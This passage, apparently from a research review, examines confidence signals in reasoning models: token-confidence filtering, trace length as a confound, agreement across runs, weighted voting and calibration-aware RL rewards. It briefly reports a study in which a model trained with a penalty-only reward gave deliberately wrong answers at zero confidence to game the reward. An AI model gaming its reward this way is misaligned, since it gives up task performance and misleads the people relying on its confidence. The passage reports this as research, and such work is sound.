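| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 87.5% | 87.4% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3-32B, HMMT 2025 | 51.9% | 63.3% | 63.3% | 62.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 90.5% | 88.9% |

DeepSeek-8B improves substantially, solving about four more of the 30 HMMT problems with the tail score. The often-quoted 99.9% accuracy is an improvement of less than one problem over the ordinary vote. Filtering made gpt-oss-120b worse on HMMT, which Fu, Wang and colleagues attribute to confident traces with wrong answers.

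DeepConf can also save tokens by stopping a trace as soon as a window's confidence falls below a threshold, which it sets from 16 complete traces on the same problem. With gpt-oss-120b on AIME 2025, DeepConf used 84.7% fewer tokens, and accuracy rose from 97.1% to 97.9%. Some of the saving comes from a separate rule that stops sampling new traces once one answer has 95% of the weighted vote.

### Is a weak window just a sign of a long trace?

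Voting accuracy is a crude measure of how well a score separates right traces from wrong ones. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (Mallappa, October 2026) measured this separation directly on 8,000 traces from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model. The model produced 16 traces for each of 200 competition problems from MATH-500 and 300 easier problems from GSM8K.

Mallappa calculated AUROC only between right and wrong traces for the same problem, so differences in difficulty between problems couldn't raise a score's AUROC. Mallappa also excluded traces that hit the token limit before giving an answer, since these are long and automatically count as wrong.

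| Score | AUROC, MATH-500 | AUROC, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Length, shorter is better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Lowest window, with length removed | 0.486 | 0.520 |

To remove the effect of length, Mallappa predicted each trace's lowest-window score from the logarithm of its length, then ranked traces by the difference between the actual and predicted scores. This ranking identified correct traces no better than chance. In this language model, the lowest-window score therefore seems to add little information about correctness beyond the token count.

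Part of the reason is how minimums work. A longer trace has more windows, and adding windows can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged. If each of $m$ independent windows has a chance $q$ of falling below some threshold, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-q)^m$$

With $q=5\%$, this is 5% for one window and 40% for ten. Overlapping windows aren't independent, so the real increase is smaller.

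This effect survives averaging over 2,048 tokens because token confidence drifts slowly, staying high or low for long stretches. If the confidences of neighbouring tokens were unrelated, the average would vary about 45 times less than single tokens do ($\sqrt{2048}\approx45$), the minimum would hardly move, and the effect would be negligible.

Mallappa tested this within single traces of at least 6,144 tokens. The lowest window was 0.74 lower on MATH-500 and 0.40 lower on GSM8K over the first 6,144 tokens than over the first 2,048. Shuffling the tokens, which removes slow drift, reduced the drop to 0.15. In random signals with the same drift as the real ones, the drops were 1.10 and 0.75. Slow drift can therefore explain the whole drop, even if the model does not become less sure as it goes on.

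This can't be the full explanation on GSM8K, where 75% of the answered traces were shorter than one window. A trace that short doesn't have several windows to take a minimum over, so its score is its average confidence. Average confidence there was lower in longer traces.

A window of 2,048 tokens may also be too wide to detect hesitation. When the model wrote a word such as "Wait", its confidence dropped sharply and recovered over about 50 tokens. On MATH-500, a moving average that mostly reflects the last few hundred tokens had an AUROC of 0.684, compared with 0.585 for DeepConf's window. The moving average didn't help on GSM8K, and length still predicted correctness better on MATH-500.

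The audit doesn't show that DeepConf's 2025 results were wrong, as Mallappa acknowledges. Those results came mostly from much larger models and harder problems. Only 31 of the MATH-500 problems had both right and wrong traces, so the 0.486 has a wide 95% interval, from 0.372 to 0.607. If uncertainty both lowers a model's confidence and lengthens its traces, correcting for length also removes some of the evidence of that uncertainty.

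### What happens with larger models, and with padding?

Results from three larger reasoning models are more favorable to token probabilities. In *U-Space*, Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral 1.1 on multiple-choice questions, olympiad mathematics and trivia. They calculated AUROC across all questions, then within ten groups of traces of similar length.

| Signal | AUROC, all traces | AUROC, similar length |
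|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.686 | 0.524 |
| Average token confidence, as in DeepConf | 0.678 | 0.661 |
| Average token entropy | 0.673 | 0.659 |
| Semantic entropy of ten answers | 0.678 | 0.660 |
| U-Lens | 0.711 | 0.692 |

Average token confidence predicts correctness almost as well among traces of similar length as it does across all traces. Measured on a single trace, it is about as informative as the spread of ten sampled answers. U-Lens, a score the researchers devised, multiplies the average token entropy by a measure of doubt read from the hidden state at the end of the trace.

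Braun and colleagues tested only the plain average, so their result isn't evidence for the lowest-window score. It does seem to conflict with Mallappa's result for the average, which was also at chance in the small model once the effect of length was removed. One likely reason is that Braun and colleagues compared traces across different questions, where a score can do better by tracking question difficulty, as the hidden-state probes did.

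Controlling for length lowered the AUROC of average confidence by a mean of only 0.018, but the effect differed between models. The AUROC fell by 0.047 for Gemma 4 and 0.033 for Qwen3.5, and rose by 0.027 for Magistral.

In another experiment, Braun and colleagues made traces longer without adding any information. They had Gemma 4 answer 24 short questions, such as what colour snow is, without reasoning. They then filled the trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3...") and measured the same scores again. They checked at every length that the original answer was still the model's most likely one, so any change in a score had nothing to do with correctness.

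Scores that add up uncertainty over the tokens kept rising, because every number in the count added a little more. Scores that take an average, including the average version of DeepConf, moved towards the value for counting, which is very predictable text. As an invented example, take 100 tokens with an average confidence of 8 and add 900 counting tokens with a confidence of 20. The average becomes

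$$\frac{100\times8+900\times20}{1000}=18.8$$

although the model has learned nothing about the question. Real traces don't count to thousands, but they do contain a lot of routine text, such as copied equations and restated conditions, which could have a milder version of the same effect. A minimum avoids this problem in long traces, since predictable text can't raise it, but it has the opposite bias that Mallappa found. Dividing by length therefore doesn't make a score independent of length.

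### How good is length on its own?

In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) proposed treating a shorter reasoning trace as a sign of higher confidence. They tested six reasoning models with 7 or 32 billion parameters, all built on Qwen2.5, on ten datasets of mostly knowledge and multiple-choice questions. According to Althoubi's summary, trace length predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.79 for the reasoning models and 0.56 to 0.60 for their base models.

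On average, the AUROC of trace length was within 0.02 to 0.03 of the AUROC of stated confidence. Length also predicted correctness about as well when the prompt didn't ask for a confidence rating.

Combining length with stated confidence worked better than either alone. Devic and colleagues put both on the same scale by subtracting the mean over the dataset and dividing by the standard deviation, which gives $z_{\text{conf}}$ and $z_{\text{length}}$, and then scored each answer by

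$$s=z_{\text{conf}}-z_{\text{length}}$$

This score was the best of the three in 110 of 120 combinations of prompt, 32-billion-parameter model and dataset. It doesn't require graded answers, but it does require a batch of questions to compute the means. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, since models repeatedly state the same few confidence values, while almost every trace has a different length.

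Devic and colleagues found that trace length still helped predict correctness after they adjusted for question difficulty, so the effect doesn't seem to come only from harder questions having longer traces. Mallappa's AUROCs of 0.715 and 0.636 independently support this, because they come from comparing traces for the same problem.

Devic and colleagues attribute the effect to "forking" tokens, places where the model is unsure how to continue, often at words such as "maybe" and "wait". The number of these tokens in a trace predicts correctness about as well as length does. Althoubi argues that such counts predict correctness only because they reflect length. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, the number of hedging words had an AUROC of 0.807, which fell to 0.474 after Althoubi removed the part that length explained.

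The two accounts may describe the same thing. If hesitation makes a trace longer, hesitation and length will be closely correlated, and removing the effect of either will make the other look useless. To separate them, an experiment would have to vary the number of hesitations while keeping length fixed. *SELFDOUBT* compares the hedging in a trace with the amount of explicit checking, so doubts the model went on to resolve count for less. It also describes length as an inconsistent predictor across models.

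### Why length works better on mathematics

Devic and colleagues concluded that training a model to reason changes the relationship between length and accuracy. Althoubi's results suggest that length can predict correctness without such training. On MATH-500, length had an AUROC of 0.838 to 0.929 across eight models. The average was 0.872 for the four set-ups with reasoning and 0.878 for the four without. Gemma-3-27B, which has no reasoning training, had the highest value.

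On Althoubi's other four benchmarks, length's AUROC was lower for every model, by 0.079 to 0.220. Length has no fitted weights that could fail to transfer, so the drop means that length itself ranks answers less well on those benchmarks.

Althoubi attributes both findings to answer format. The AUROC of length ranged from 0.757 to 0.965 on mathematics with open answers, and from 0.521 to 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. All the figures quoted from Devic and colleagues fall within the second range. According to Althoubi, traces on open mathematics problems vary widely in length and get longer as the problems get harder, while traces on multiple-choice questions vary much less in length.

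Lucky guesses make multiple-choice questions harder for any confidence channel. If a model with accuracy $a$ knows some answers and guesses the rest with a chance $c$ of being right, it knows a share $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$ of them. No signal can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so the highest possible AUROC is

$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{(1-K)\,c}{a}$$

Gemma-3-12B answers 38.6% of the four-option questions in GPQA Diamond correctly, which puts this limit at only 0.735. The limit is 0.902 for Qwen3-8B with thinking on, so guessing explains only part of the drop for the more accurate models.

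Format probably doesn't fully explain the difference between the studies either. All of Althoubi's open-ended questions are mathematics, so format and subject change together. Devic and colleagues also included trivia with free-text answers, so the two studies differ in subject as well as format. The range of difficulty may matter more. MATH-500 mixes easy and hard problems, and length can predict correctness well just by separating the easy ones from the hard ones. When Mallappa compared traces on the same MATH-500 problem, the AUROC was 0.715, well below Althoubi's range, though for a different model.

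A cut-off such as "distrust anything over 10,000 tokens" will need resetting for each task and model. Unlike every score based on token probabilities, length can be used by customers of closed models. They pay by the token, so they can see roughly how much a model wrote.

### What does the shape of the confidence curve add?

An average or a minimum discards most of the information about how confidence develops. Two studies from May 2026 used more of the curve.

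In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) summarised the curves of six uncertainty measures, including token entropy. For each curve, they recorded the average level in the early, middle and late parts of the trace, the slope, and how closely the curve follows a straight line. They then trained a classifier on the resulting 30 numbers. They tested five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table compares the classifier's AUROC on GSM8K with that of Self-Certainty, an average confidence score.

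| Model | Shape of the curve | Self-Certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.783 | 0.491 |
| Llama 3.2 (1B) | 0.758 | 0.566 |
| Qwen2.5 (0.5B) | 0.807 | 0.689 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5B) | 0.786 | 0.703 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.727 | 0.728 |

The shape of the curve helps most in models without reasoning training. Of the two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Qwen gains 0.083 and Qwen3 gains nothing. The classifier also has an advantage in this comparison because it learned from graded answers, which Self-Certainty does not use.

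The classifier still reached an AUROC of up to 0.801 with only the first 300 tokens. That was probably for Qwen2.5, the only model with a higher score on full traces. Qwen2.5 isn't a reasoning model and may use only a few hundred tokens on a grade-school problem, so 300 tokens could be most of its trace.

Wrong traces had higher uncertainty throughout, but Grünefeld and colleagues contradict themselves about the slope. In their detailed results, uncertainty mostly falls more steeply in correct traces, while in their discussion they describe a steeper fall as a sign of error. Uncertainty follows a straighter line in correct traces than in wrong ones for Llama 3.1, but the reverse is true for the reasoning models, so straightness isn't a stable sign of correctness either.

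Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small neural network to learn which patterns in a trace's last 2,048 token confidences predict correctness. They computed the confidences as in DeepConf and gave the network no text. The training and test traces both came from R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B but covered different questions. The network had a higher AUROC than the tail score on GSM8K, MATH and MMLU, whatever tail length they used. This shows that a plain average of the tail misses some information.

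Weighting votes by the network's score raised accuracy by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points over an ordinary vote among 128 traces. On ReClor, a set of hard multiple-choice questions about logical arguments, the network was only modestly better than chance with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, though it did much better with a 7-billion-parameter one.

Neither study compared its classifier with length alone, which matters in light of Mallappa's audit. Liu and colleagues padded traces shorter than 2,048 tokens with zeros. They excluded the zeros from the final summary, but the network might still have detected where the trace began and therefore how long it was. In Mallappa's data from the same model, three-quarters of the answered GSM8K traces were shorter than 2,048 tokens.

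### Where does failure become visible?

Liu and colleagues found the most information about correctness near the end of the trace, whereas Grünefeld and colleagues could predict errors from the beginning. In June 2026, Thoria and colleagues proposed that the most informative part of the trace depends on how the model fails.

They trained classifiers on token probabilities from the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens and compared them with classifiers that used the full trace. They measured how well each classifier found wrong answers by the area under its precision-recall curve. Each of the 23 cases paired one model with one benchmark, and a few included only problems of one difficulty level.

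In 14 cases, an early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did. Thoria and colleagues call this pattern committed failure, and they call the length at which prediction is best the commitment point. In the other nine cases, which they call persistent uncertainty, the full trace predicted failure about as well as any early part, or better.

Stopping at the commitment point improved the measure by an average of only 0.013, with a 95% interval from 0.005 to 0.020. Even this may be too high, because the paper uses the best of several lengths for each case, and the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is. The paper also cites the positive gain in all 14 cases of committed failure as evidence for the theory, but a case had to have a positive gain to be included in that group.

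Trace length is less of a problem here, at least for the early parts. A score based on the first 512 tokens uses the same number whether the full trace has 2,000 or 10,000, so it can't simply measure length. Thoria and colleagues also removed any text after the final answer before scoring the full traces, though the reasoning before the answer could still differ in length.

A commitment point in this sense is where a classifier does best, which isn't necessarily where the model settles on an answer. Scalena and colleagues used forced answers to locate more directly where the model settles. Nobody has yet checked whether the two points coincide in the same traces.

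## Does agreement between separate reasoning runs stay informative?

Agreement between separate runs usually stays informative after a model reasons, and on mathematics it often becomes more informative. But it can reveal a mistake only if the model makes it in some runs and not others. When most runs share a mistake, agreement is high even though the answer is wrong. These shared mistakes seem to make up a larger proportion of a model's errors once it reasons.

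### What the share of votes estimates

Each new run samples a new trace, so the share of $K$ runs that give answer $y$ estimates the model's overall chance of giving it:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathbf{1}[y_k=y]\approx P(y\mid x)$$

In the earlier 60–40 example, about six runs in ten give A, so the vote share shows the uncertainty that a single answer token can't.

The estimate is rough with few runs. Its standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/K}$, or about 0.15 for ten runs in this example. Agreement is also biased upwards, because it is the share of whichever answer happened to be most common. A model evenly split between two answers would have an average agreement of 0.62 over ten runs.

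A model that has learned a misconception could give the same wrong answer every time, so even a perfect estimate of $P(y\mid x)$ isn't the chance that the answer is right.

### Better on mathematics, worse on pets

Welch and colleagues ran each model ten times on every question about an image. The table gives the PRR of agreement for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and its reasoning-trained version.

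| Dataset | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
| OK-VQA | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

On MathVista, reasoning roughly doubles how well agreement between runs ranks right answers above wrong ones, while the PRR of the answer-token probability falls almost to zero in the reasoning-trained model. Average agreement, estimated by adding ECE to accuracy, barely changes. It is about 88% without reasoning, 87% with prompted reasoning and 89% in the reasoning-trained model. With reasoning, the runs therefore seem to disagree less often on questions the model gets right and more often on questions it gets wrong.

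Without reasoning, the model picked the same letter in an estimated 91% of runs on the MMMU-Pro-Vision exam questions, but only 38.5% of its most common answers were right. Agreement can't identify many errors when the model nearly always gives the same answer. Prompting the model to reason lowered average agreement to about 82% and raised accuracy to 48%.

Prompted reasoning raised the PRR of agreement in all 12 combinations of model and dataset outside Oxford-IIIT Pet, but lowered it for all four models on that dataset. Welch and colleagues' conclusion that agreement is robust under reasoning is therefore too strong for pet breeds. The loss depends partly on the measure, since the rank correlation between agreement and correctness rose for two of the four models on Oxford-IIIT Pet. Perhaps reasoning about pet images adds variation that has little to do with whether the model recognises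 the breed.

Signals that take less compute than repeated runs work better on pets. The token probability of a single direct answer has a PRR of 0.710. Asking the reasoning-trained model whether its answer is correct gives 0.538, more than twice the PRR of its agreement over ten runs.

Calibration improved more consistently than ranking. Prompted reasoning lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16 combinations, including those on pets.

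On text questions, Althoubi found that agreement ranked answers slightly less well with thinking on. For Qwen3-8B, agreement's AUROC fell from 0.952 to 0.918 on MATH-500 and from 0.869 to 0.805 on the other four benchmarks combined. The 32-billion-parameter model showed similar losses. Agreement was better with thinking off on only three of the five benchmarks. Turning thinking on made almost no difference on GPQA Diamond, but on MMLU-Pro it lowered the AUROC for Qwen3-8B from 0.852 to 0.723.

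The two studies' results probably differ because their baselines do. Qwen3 still reasons at some length with thinking off, so disagreement between its runs can already be informative, whereas the image models without reasoning answered immediately.

In Althoubi's data, agreement between runs was still much more informative than the answer tokens. Across the eight set-ups, average AUROC ranged from 0.828 to 0.879 for the entropy of the eight sampled answers, and from 0.453 to 0.621 for the entropy of the answer tokens in the same runs.

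### Do wrong answers agree more often?

A majority vote can discard wrong answers if they are scattered, but not if they all match. Althoubi measures this with a collision index, the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same question are identical. If $n$ runs are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

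Suppose three of eight runs are right and five are wrong.

| Wrong answers | Collision index | Agreement | Winner of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split 4 and 1 | $12/20=0.6$ | 4 of 8 | A wrong answer |
| Split 2, 1, 1 and 1 | $2/20=0.1$ | 3 of 8 | The right answer |

The model is right equally often in both cases, but the vote picks the wrong answer in the first. Agreement is higher in that case, so a confidence score based on agreement is higher for the wrong answer there than for the right answer in the second case.

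With thinking on, wrong answers coincided more often in all ten comparisons of the same weights on the same benchmark.

| Benchmark | 8B, thinking off | 8B, thinking on | 32B, thinking off | 32B, thinking on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
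| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

The index is defined only for questions with at least two wrong answers, and thinking reduces the number of such questions. On MATH-500, Qwen3-8B had 117 with thinking off and 25 with it on. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on questions that qualified in both modes. Nine of the ten comparisons had enough questions, and the index rose in all nine, by a median of 0.124. Only four of these increases had a 95% interval that excluded zero, so the evidence is that all nine changes were in the same direction. The ten comparisons also come from only two sets of weights.

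Reasoning can produce this result without making any wrong answer more common. Suppose that in eight runs with thinking off, a model is right once, gives the same wrong answer four times and gives three other wrong answers once each. The index is $12/42=0.29$. If thinking corrects those three, the model is right four times and the other four runs still share the wrong answer. The index rises to 1, although that answer is no more common than before, and the vote improves from a loss to a tie. Reasoning may therefore concentrate errors mainly by removing the scattered ones.

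This would fit the opposing effect that Althoubi reports. A vote is most at risk on questions where fewer than half the runs are right. Across the ten comparisons, such questions averaged 36.9% of the total with thinking off and 13.6% with it on. More than half of that drop comes from AIME, where thinking greatly raised accuracy. On GPQA Diamond, the share for the smaller model fell only from 47.0% to 33.9%. Some of these questions are ones that every run gets wrong, so no vote could answer them correctly.

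The two effects roughly cancel out in the accuracy of the vote. On MATH-500, voting over eight runs instead of using one removed about a quarter of the errors, whether or not the models reasoned. On the other benchmarks, reasoning models gained more from voting, which removed 16% of their errors compared with 9% for non-reasoning models.

### When every run repeats the mistake

Voting picks the most common answer, even if it is wrong. If 30% of runs are right and 50% share one wrong answer, a vote over many runs will almost always choose the wrong one. Bahuguna found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of GPQA Diamond questions for the small Qwen model and on 65.7% for a small Llama model. Overall accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because the gains on the other questions were larger.

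In the extreme case, the same error appears in every run. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.882 when the wrong answers varied between samples and 0.461 when they were self-consistent. The low score is almost guaranteed because self-consistent errors are defined by perfect agreement, so a right answer can at best tie with them on entropy. Results from other signals are more informative because the definition doesn't prevent those signals from working. A hidden-state probe reached 0.792 on the self-consistent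 errors, and combining it with a probe on a second model that read the same answer raised this to 0.866.

The study tested no reasoning models, and its questions needed little reasoning, so it can't show whether long traces make self-consistent errors rarer.

In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) tested agreement on harder questions, using 50 samples per question collected by 53 graduate students. These models, from the GPT-4.1 family, weren't trained to reason at length either. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-4.1's agreement was at least 0.8 in 77% of cases, and 48% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. They were only slightly more reliable than its answers overall, 52% of which were wrong.

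When GPT-4.1 mini answered directly, 39% of its high-agreement answers were wrong. With step-by-step prompting, the share fell to 28%, while average agreement hardly changed. However, the improvement in the correlation between agreement and correctness was borderline.

Ding also ran three Claude models that reason internally, with ten samples on each of 48 questions. Among answers with agreement of at least 0.8, 36% were wrong for Claude Opus 4.7 and 20% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures are weak evidence about long reasoning. Opus 4.7's most common answers were right only 58% of the time, below the 63% that Qwen3-8B achieved per run with thinking on in Althoubi's study, so Opus 4.7 probably reasoned very little. Some of the reference answers may also be wrong.

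Some of the agreement between runs on multiple-choice questions comes from an option's position rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the options of 48 questions, GPT-4.1 mini's most common answer kept the same content for only 35% of them. Anyone measuring agreement on such questions should shuffle the options between runs.

Comparing answers from different models might catch errors that one model repeats, but the evidence is mixed. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error for only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's self-consistent errors. In Ding's data, when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time. Ding's rates are higher partly because they count only questions that both models got wrong and each question has just three wrong options.

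### Does it help to weight the votes?

A weighted vote adds up the confidence of the runs that gave each answer instead of counting every run equally. Althoubi tried seven kinds of weight on eight models and five benchmarks, with eight runs per question. None of the 280 tests showed a significant improvement over plain voting after correction for the number of tests. Even without the correction, only five had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance.

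Weighted and plain voting agreed in 98.5% of cases. Where they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may have a small benefit that can't be detected with eight runs.

Weighting votes by confidence rarely changes the winner because an answer with $m$ votes can overtake one with $n$ votes only if its average weight is more than $n/m$ times as high. In a five-to-three vote, the minority answer's average weight would have to be more than about 1.67 times the majority's. If the five runs each have a confidence of 80% and the three each have 95%, the totals are 4.00 and 2.85, and the majority still wins.

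In the DeepConf experiments, Fu and colleagues used 512 traces per question. Weighting all the traces by average token confidence changed accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. The larger gains came from discarding 90% of the traces before the vote. Althoubi didn't test filtering.

Weighting votes by confidence can change more outcomes when the weights differ more. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that weighted voting beat plain voting on eight classification tasks for GPT-4.1 nano, which isn't a reasoning model. The model rated its confidence from 0 to 10 or chose one of three levels worth 3, 2 and 1 votes. But the plain vote used runs in which the prompt didn't ask for a confidence rating, so the change in prompt may account for some of the difference.

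How much weighted voting helps also depends on the quality of the weights. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares two models with nearly the same accuracy in a single run. The one trained to be more confident in right answers than in wrong ones gained consistently more from weighted voting.

### How many runs are worth paying for?

With thinking on, the two Qwen3 models wrote an average of 6,324 tokens per problem, compared with 1,405 with it off. Eight runs therefore take about 50,600 tokens instead of 11,200. Fu and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B 512 times on each of the 30 AIME 2025 problems, which took 243 million tokens. Voting across those runs raised accuracy from 71.7% to 80.1%.

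Runs can take place in parallel, so extra runs add to the bill but needn't add to the waiting time. Stopping once enough runs agree also helps. In a simulation on Ding's samples, this reduced the average number of runs from 50 to 19.8 without increasing the error rate.

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, suggest a method that needs only two runs. They tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks, comparing agreement between runs, stated confidence (averaged over the runs that gave the most common answer), and the plain average of these two signals. The table gives the AUROC of each.

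| Signal | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 run | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence, 8 runs | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement, 2 runs | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 runs | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Both signals, 2 runs | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

Combining agreement with stated confidence over two runs ranks answers better than using either signal alone over eight. Some of the gain may come from breaking ties, because two runs can only agree or disagree, while stated confidence can take many values. But agreement must also add information that stated confidence lacks, because averaging stated confidence over eight runs still gives a worse ranking. Even if a trace's stated confidence summarises the alternatives in that trace, other runs evidently reach some that it doesn't include.

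On average, agreement performed worse than stated confidence at the same number of runs. It was clearly better only on AIME and law. With eight runs, its AUROC on AIME was 0.900, compared with 0.817 for stated confidence, though the AIME set had only 60 problems.

When agreement is the only confidence signal used, many short runs can be a better use of tokens than a few long ones. Del and colleagues compared gpt-oss-20b at low and high reasoning effort with equal token budgets, and found that agreement was a markedly weaker signal at high effort in mathematics, physics and psychology. The budget allows fewer runs at high effort, which probably explains part of the difference. But short runs are less accurate on hard problems, so their agreement may be a poor guide to the answer the model would reach with more reasoning.

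## Does training on correct answers distort stated confidence, and can training repair it?

Training that rewards only correct answers often pushes a model's stated confidence towards 100%, even on kinds of question the training didn't include. Adding a reward for honest confidence repairs much of this, mostly by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy. Models usually also get better at giving wrong answers lower confidence than right ones, but that improvement is smaller, and on some new tasks it is close to zero.

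### A reward that ignores the number

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers. The model writes several responses to each question, a program grades them, and an update to the weights makes the better ones more likely. The standard reward $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is

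$$\mathbb{E}[z]=p$$

This doesn't depend on $q$, so a response that honestly states 60% earns no more than one that states 100%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that the same reward also makes guessing worthwhile, because a wrong answer scores no lower than declining to answer.

But the reward doesn't favour overstatement either, so only experiments can show how training changes stated confidence. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of the training questions so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They tested it on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions about facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

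On HotpotQA, correctness-only training cut ECE from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%. On the six new tasks, accuracy barely changed and ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Adding accuracy and ECE gives an average confidence of about 93% before training and almost 100% after it. AUROC after training was 0.50, so stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

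Some of this may come from how the researchers asked for confidence. The model had never stated a confidence during training, so they appended a sentence that forced it to write a number. When they had it analyse its uncertainty first, ECE on the new tasks was 0.39, about the same as before training. In two other models, OLMo-2-7B and Qwen3-8B, training only on correctness barely changed ECE on new tasks.

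*CALIBER* offers a better test because every run starts from a model that already writes its confidence in the required format. Training on mathematics with a reward only for correctness raised ECE on all three sets of new questions, for both the 7-billion-parameter and 30-billion-parameter models. On GPQA Diamond, the larger model's accuracy rose from 54% to 60%, but its ECE rose from 0.248 to 0.400 and its AUROC fell from 0.626 to 0.503. Its average confidence must have risen from about 79% to 100%. The reward can't have caused this directly, so it is presumably a side effect of weight changes that improved the answers.

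Training on correct answers doesn't always have this effect. Zeng and colleagues found that the stated confidence of Skywork-OR1, which also learned from rewards for correct answers, separated right from wrong answers on AIME very well. Damani's correctness-only model averaged only 92 tokens per HotpotQA question, so its results may be weak evidence about models that reason at length.

### A reward that peaks at the honest number

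Damani and colleagues have the model state $q$ during training and subtract a penalty, the squared error that the Brier score averages:

$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

A right answer then earns $1-(1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. The expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p\bigl[1-(1-q)^2\bigr]-(1-p)\,q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

The last form shows that the reward is highest when $q=p$. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 0.95 earns 0.2375 on average and stating 0.6 earns 0.36.

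When the model states its true probability of being right, $p$, its expected reward is $p^2$. This grows with $p$, so the model can't gain by choosing an answer that is less likely to be right. A reward that contains only the penalty lacks this property, because the best strategy is then to give a wrong answer on purpose with a confidence of 0. A model that Damani and colleagues trained this way adopted this strategy, and its accuracy fell to zero.

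The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, can cause the same problem even with the reward for correctness included. If an answer has probability $p$ of being correct, stating that probability as the confidence earns an expected reward of $p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)$. This is $-0.19$ at $p=0.5$, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0. On an artificial task with very uncertain outcomes, a model trained with this reward almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence. On HotpotQA, it still attempted the questions, with 59.5% accuracy.

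The table compares confidence signals for Qwen2.5-7B after training on HotpotQA. The calibration reward is Damani's $R$, and the classifier is a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Signal | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before training | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
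| Stated confidence, correctness reward | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Answer-token probability, correctness reward | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Separate classifier, correctness reward | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Stated confidence, calibration reward | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The calibration reward improved both scale and ranking, and it lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a percentage point. On the new tasks, stated confidence ranked answers better than any of the alternatives, but an ECE of 0.21 is still poor. When Damani and colleagues trained the same model on mathematics instead, the gain in ranking on new tasks was smaller, with an AUROC of 0.60. Questions with missing paragraphs may better train a model to recognize when it lacks the information to answer.

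After answering, the trained model also writes an analysis of its uncertainty before it states its confidence. Skipping the analysis raised ECE on the new tasks only from 0.21 to 0.26, so most of the benefit comes from the reward.

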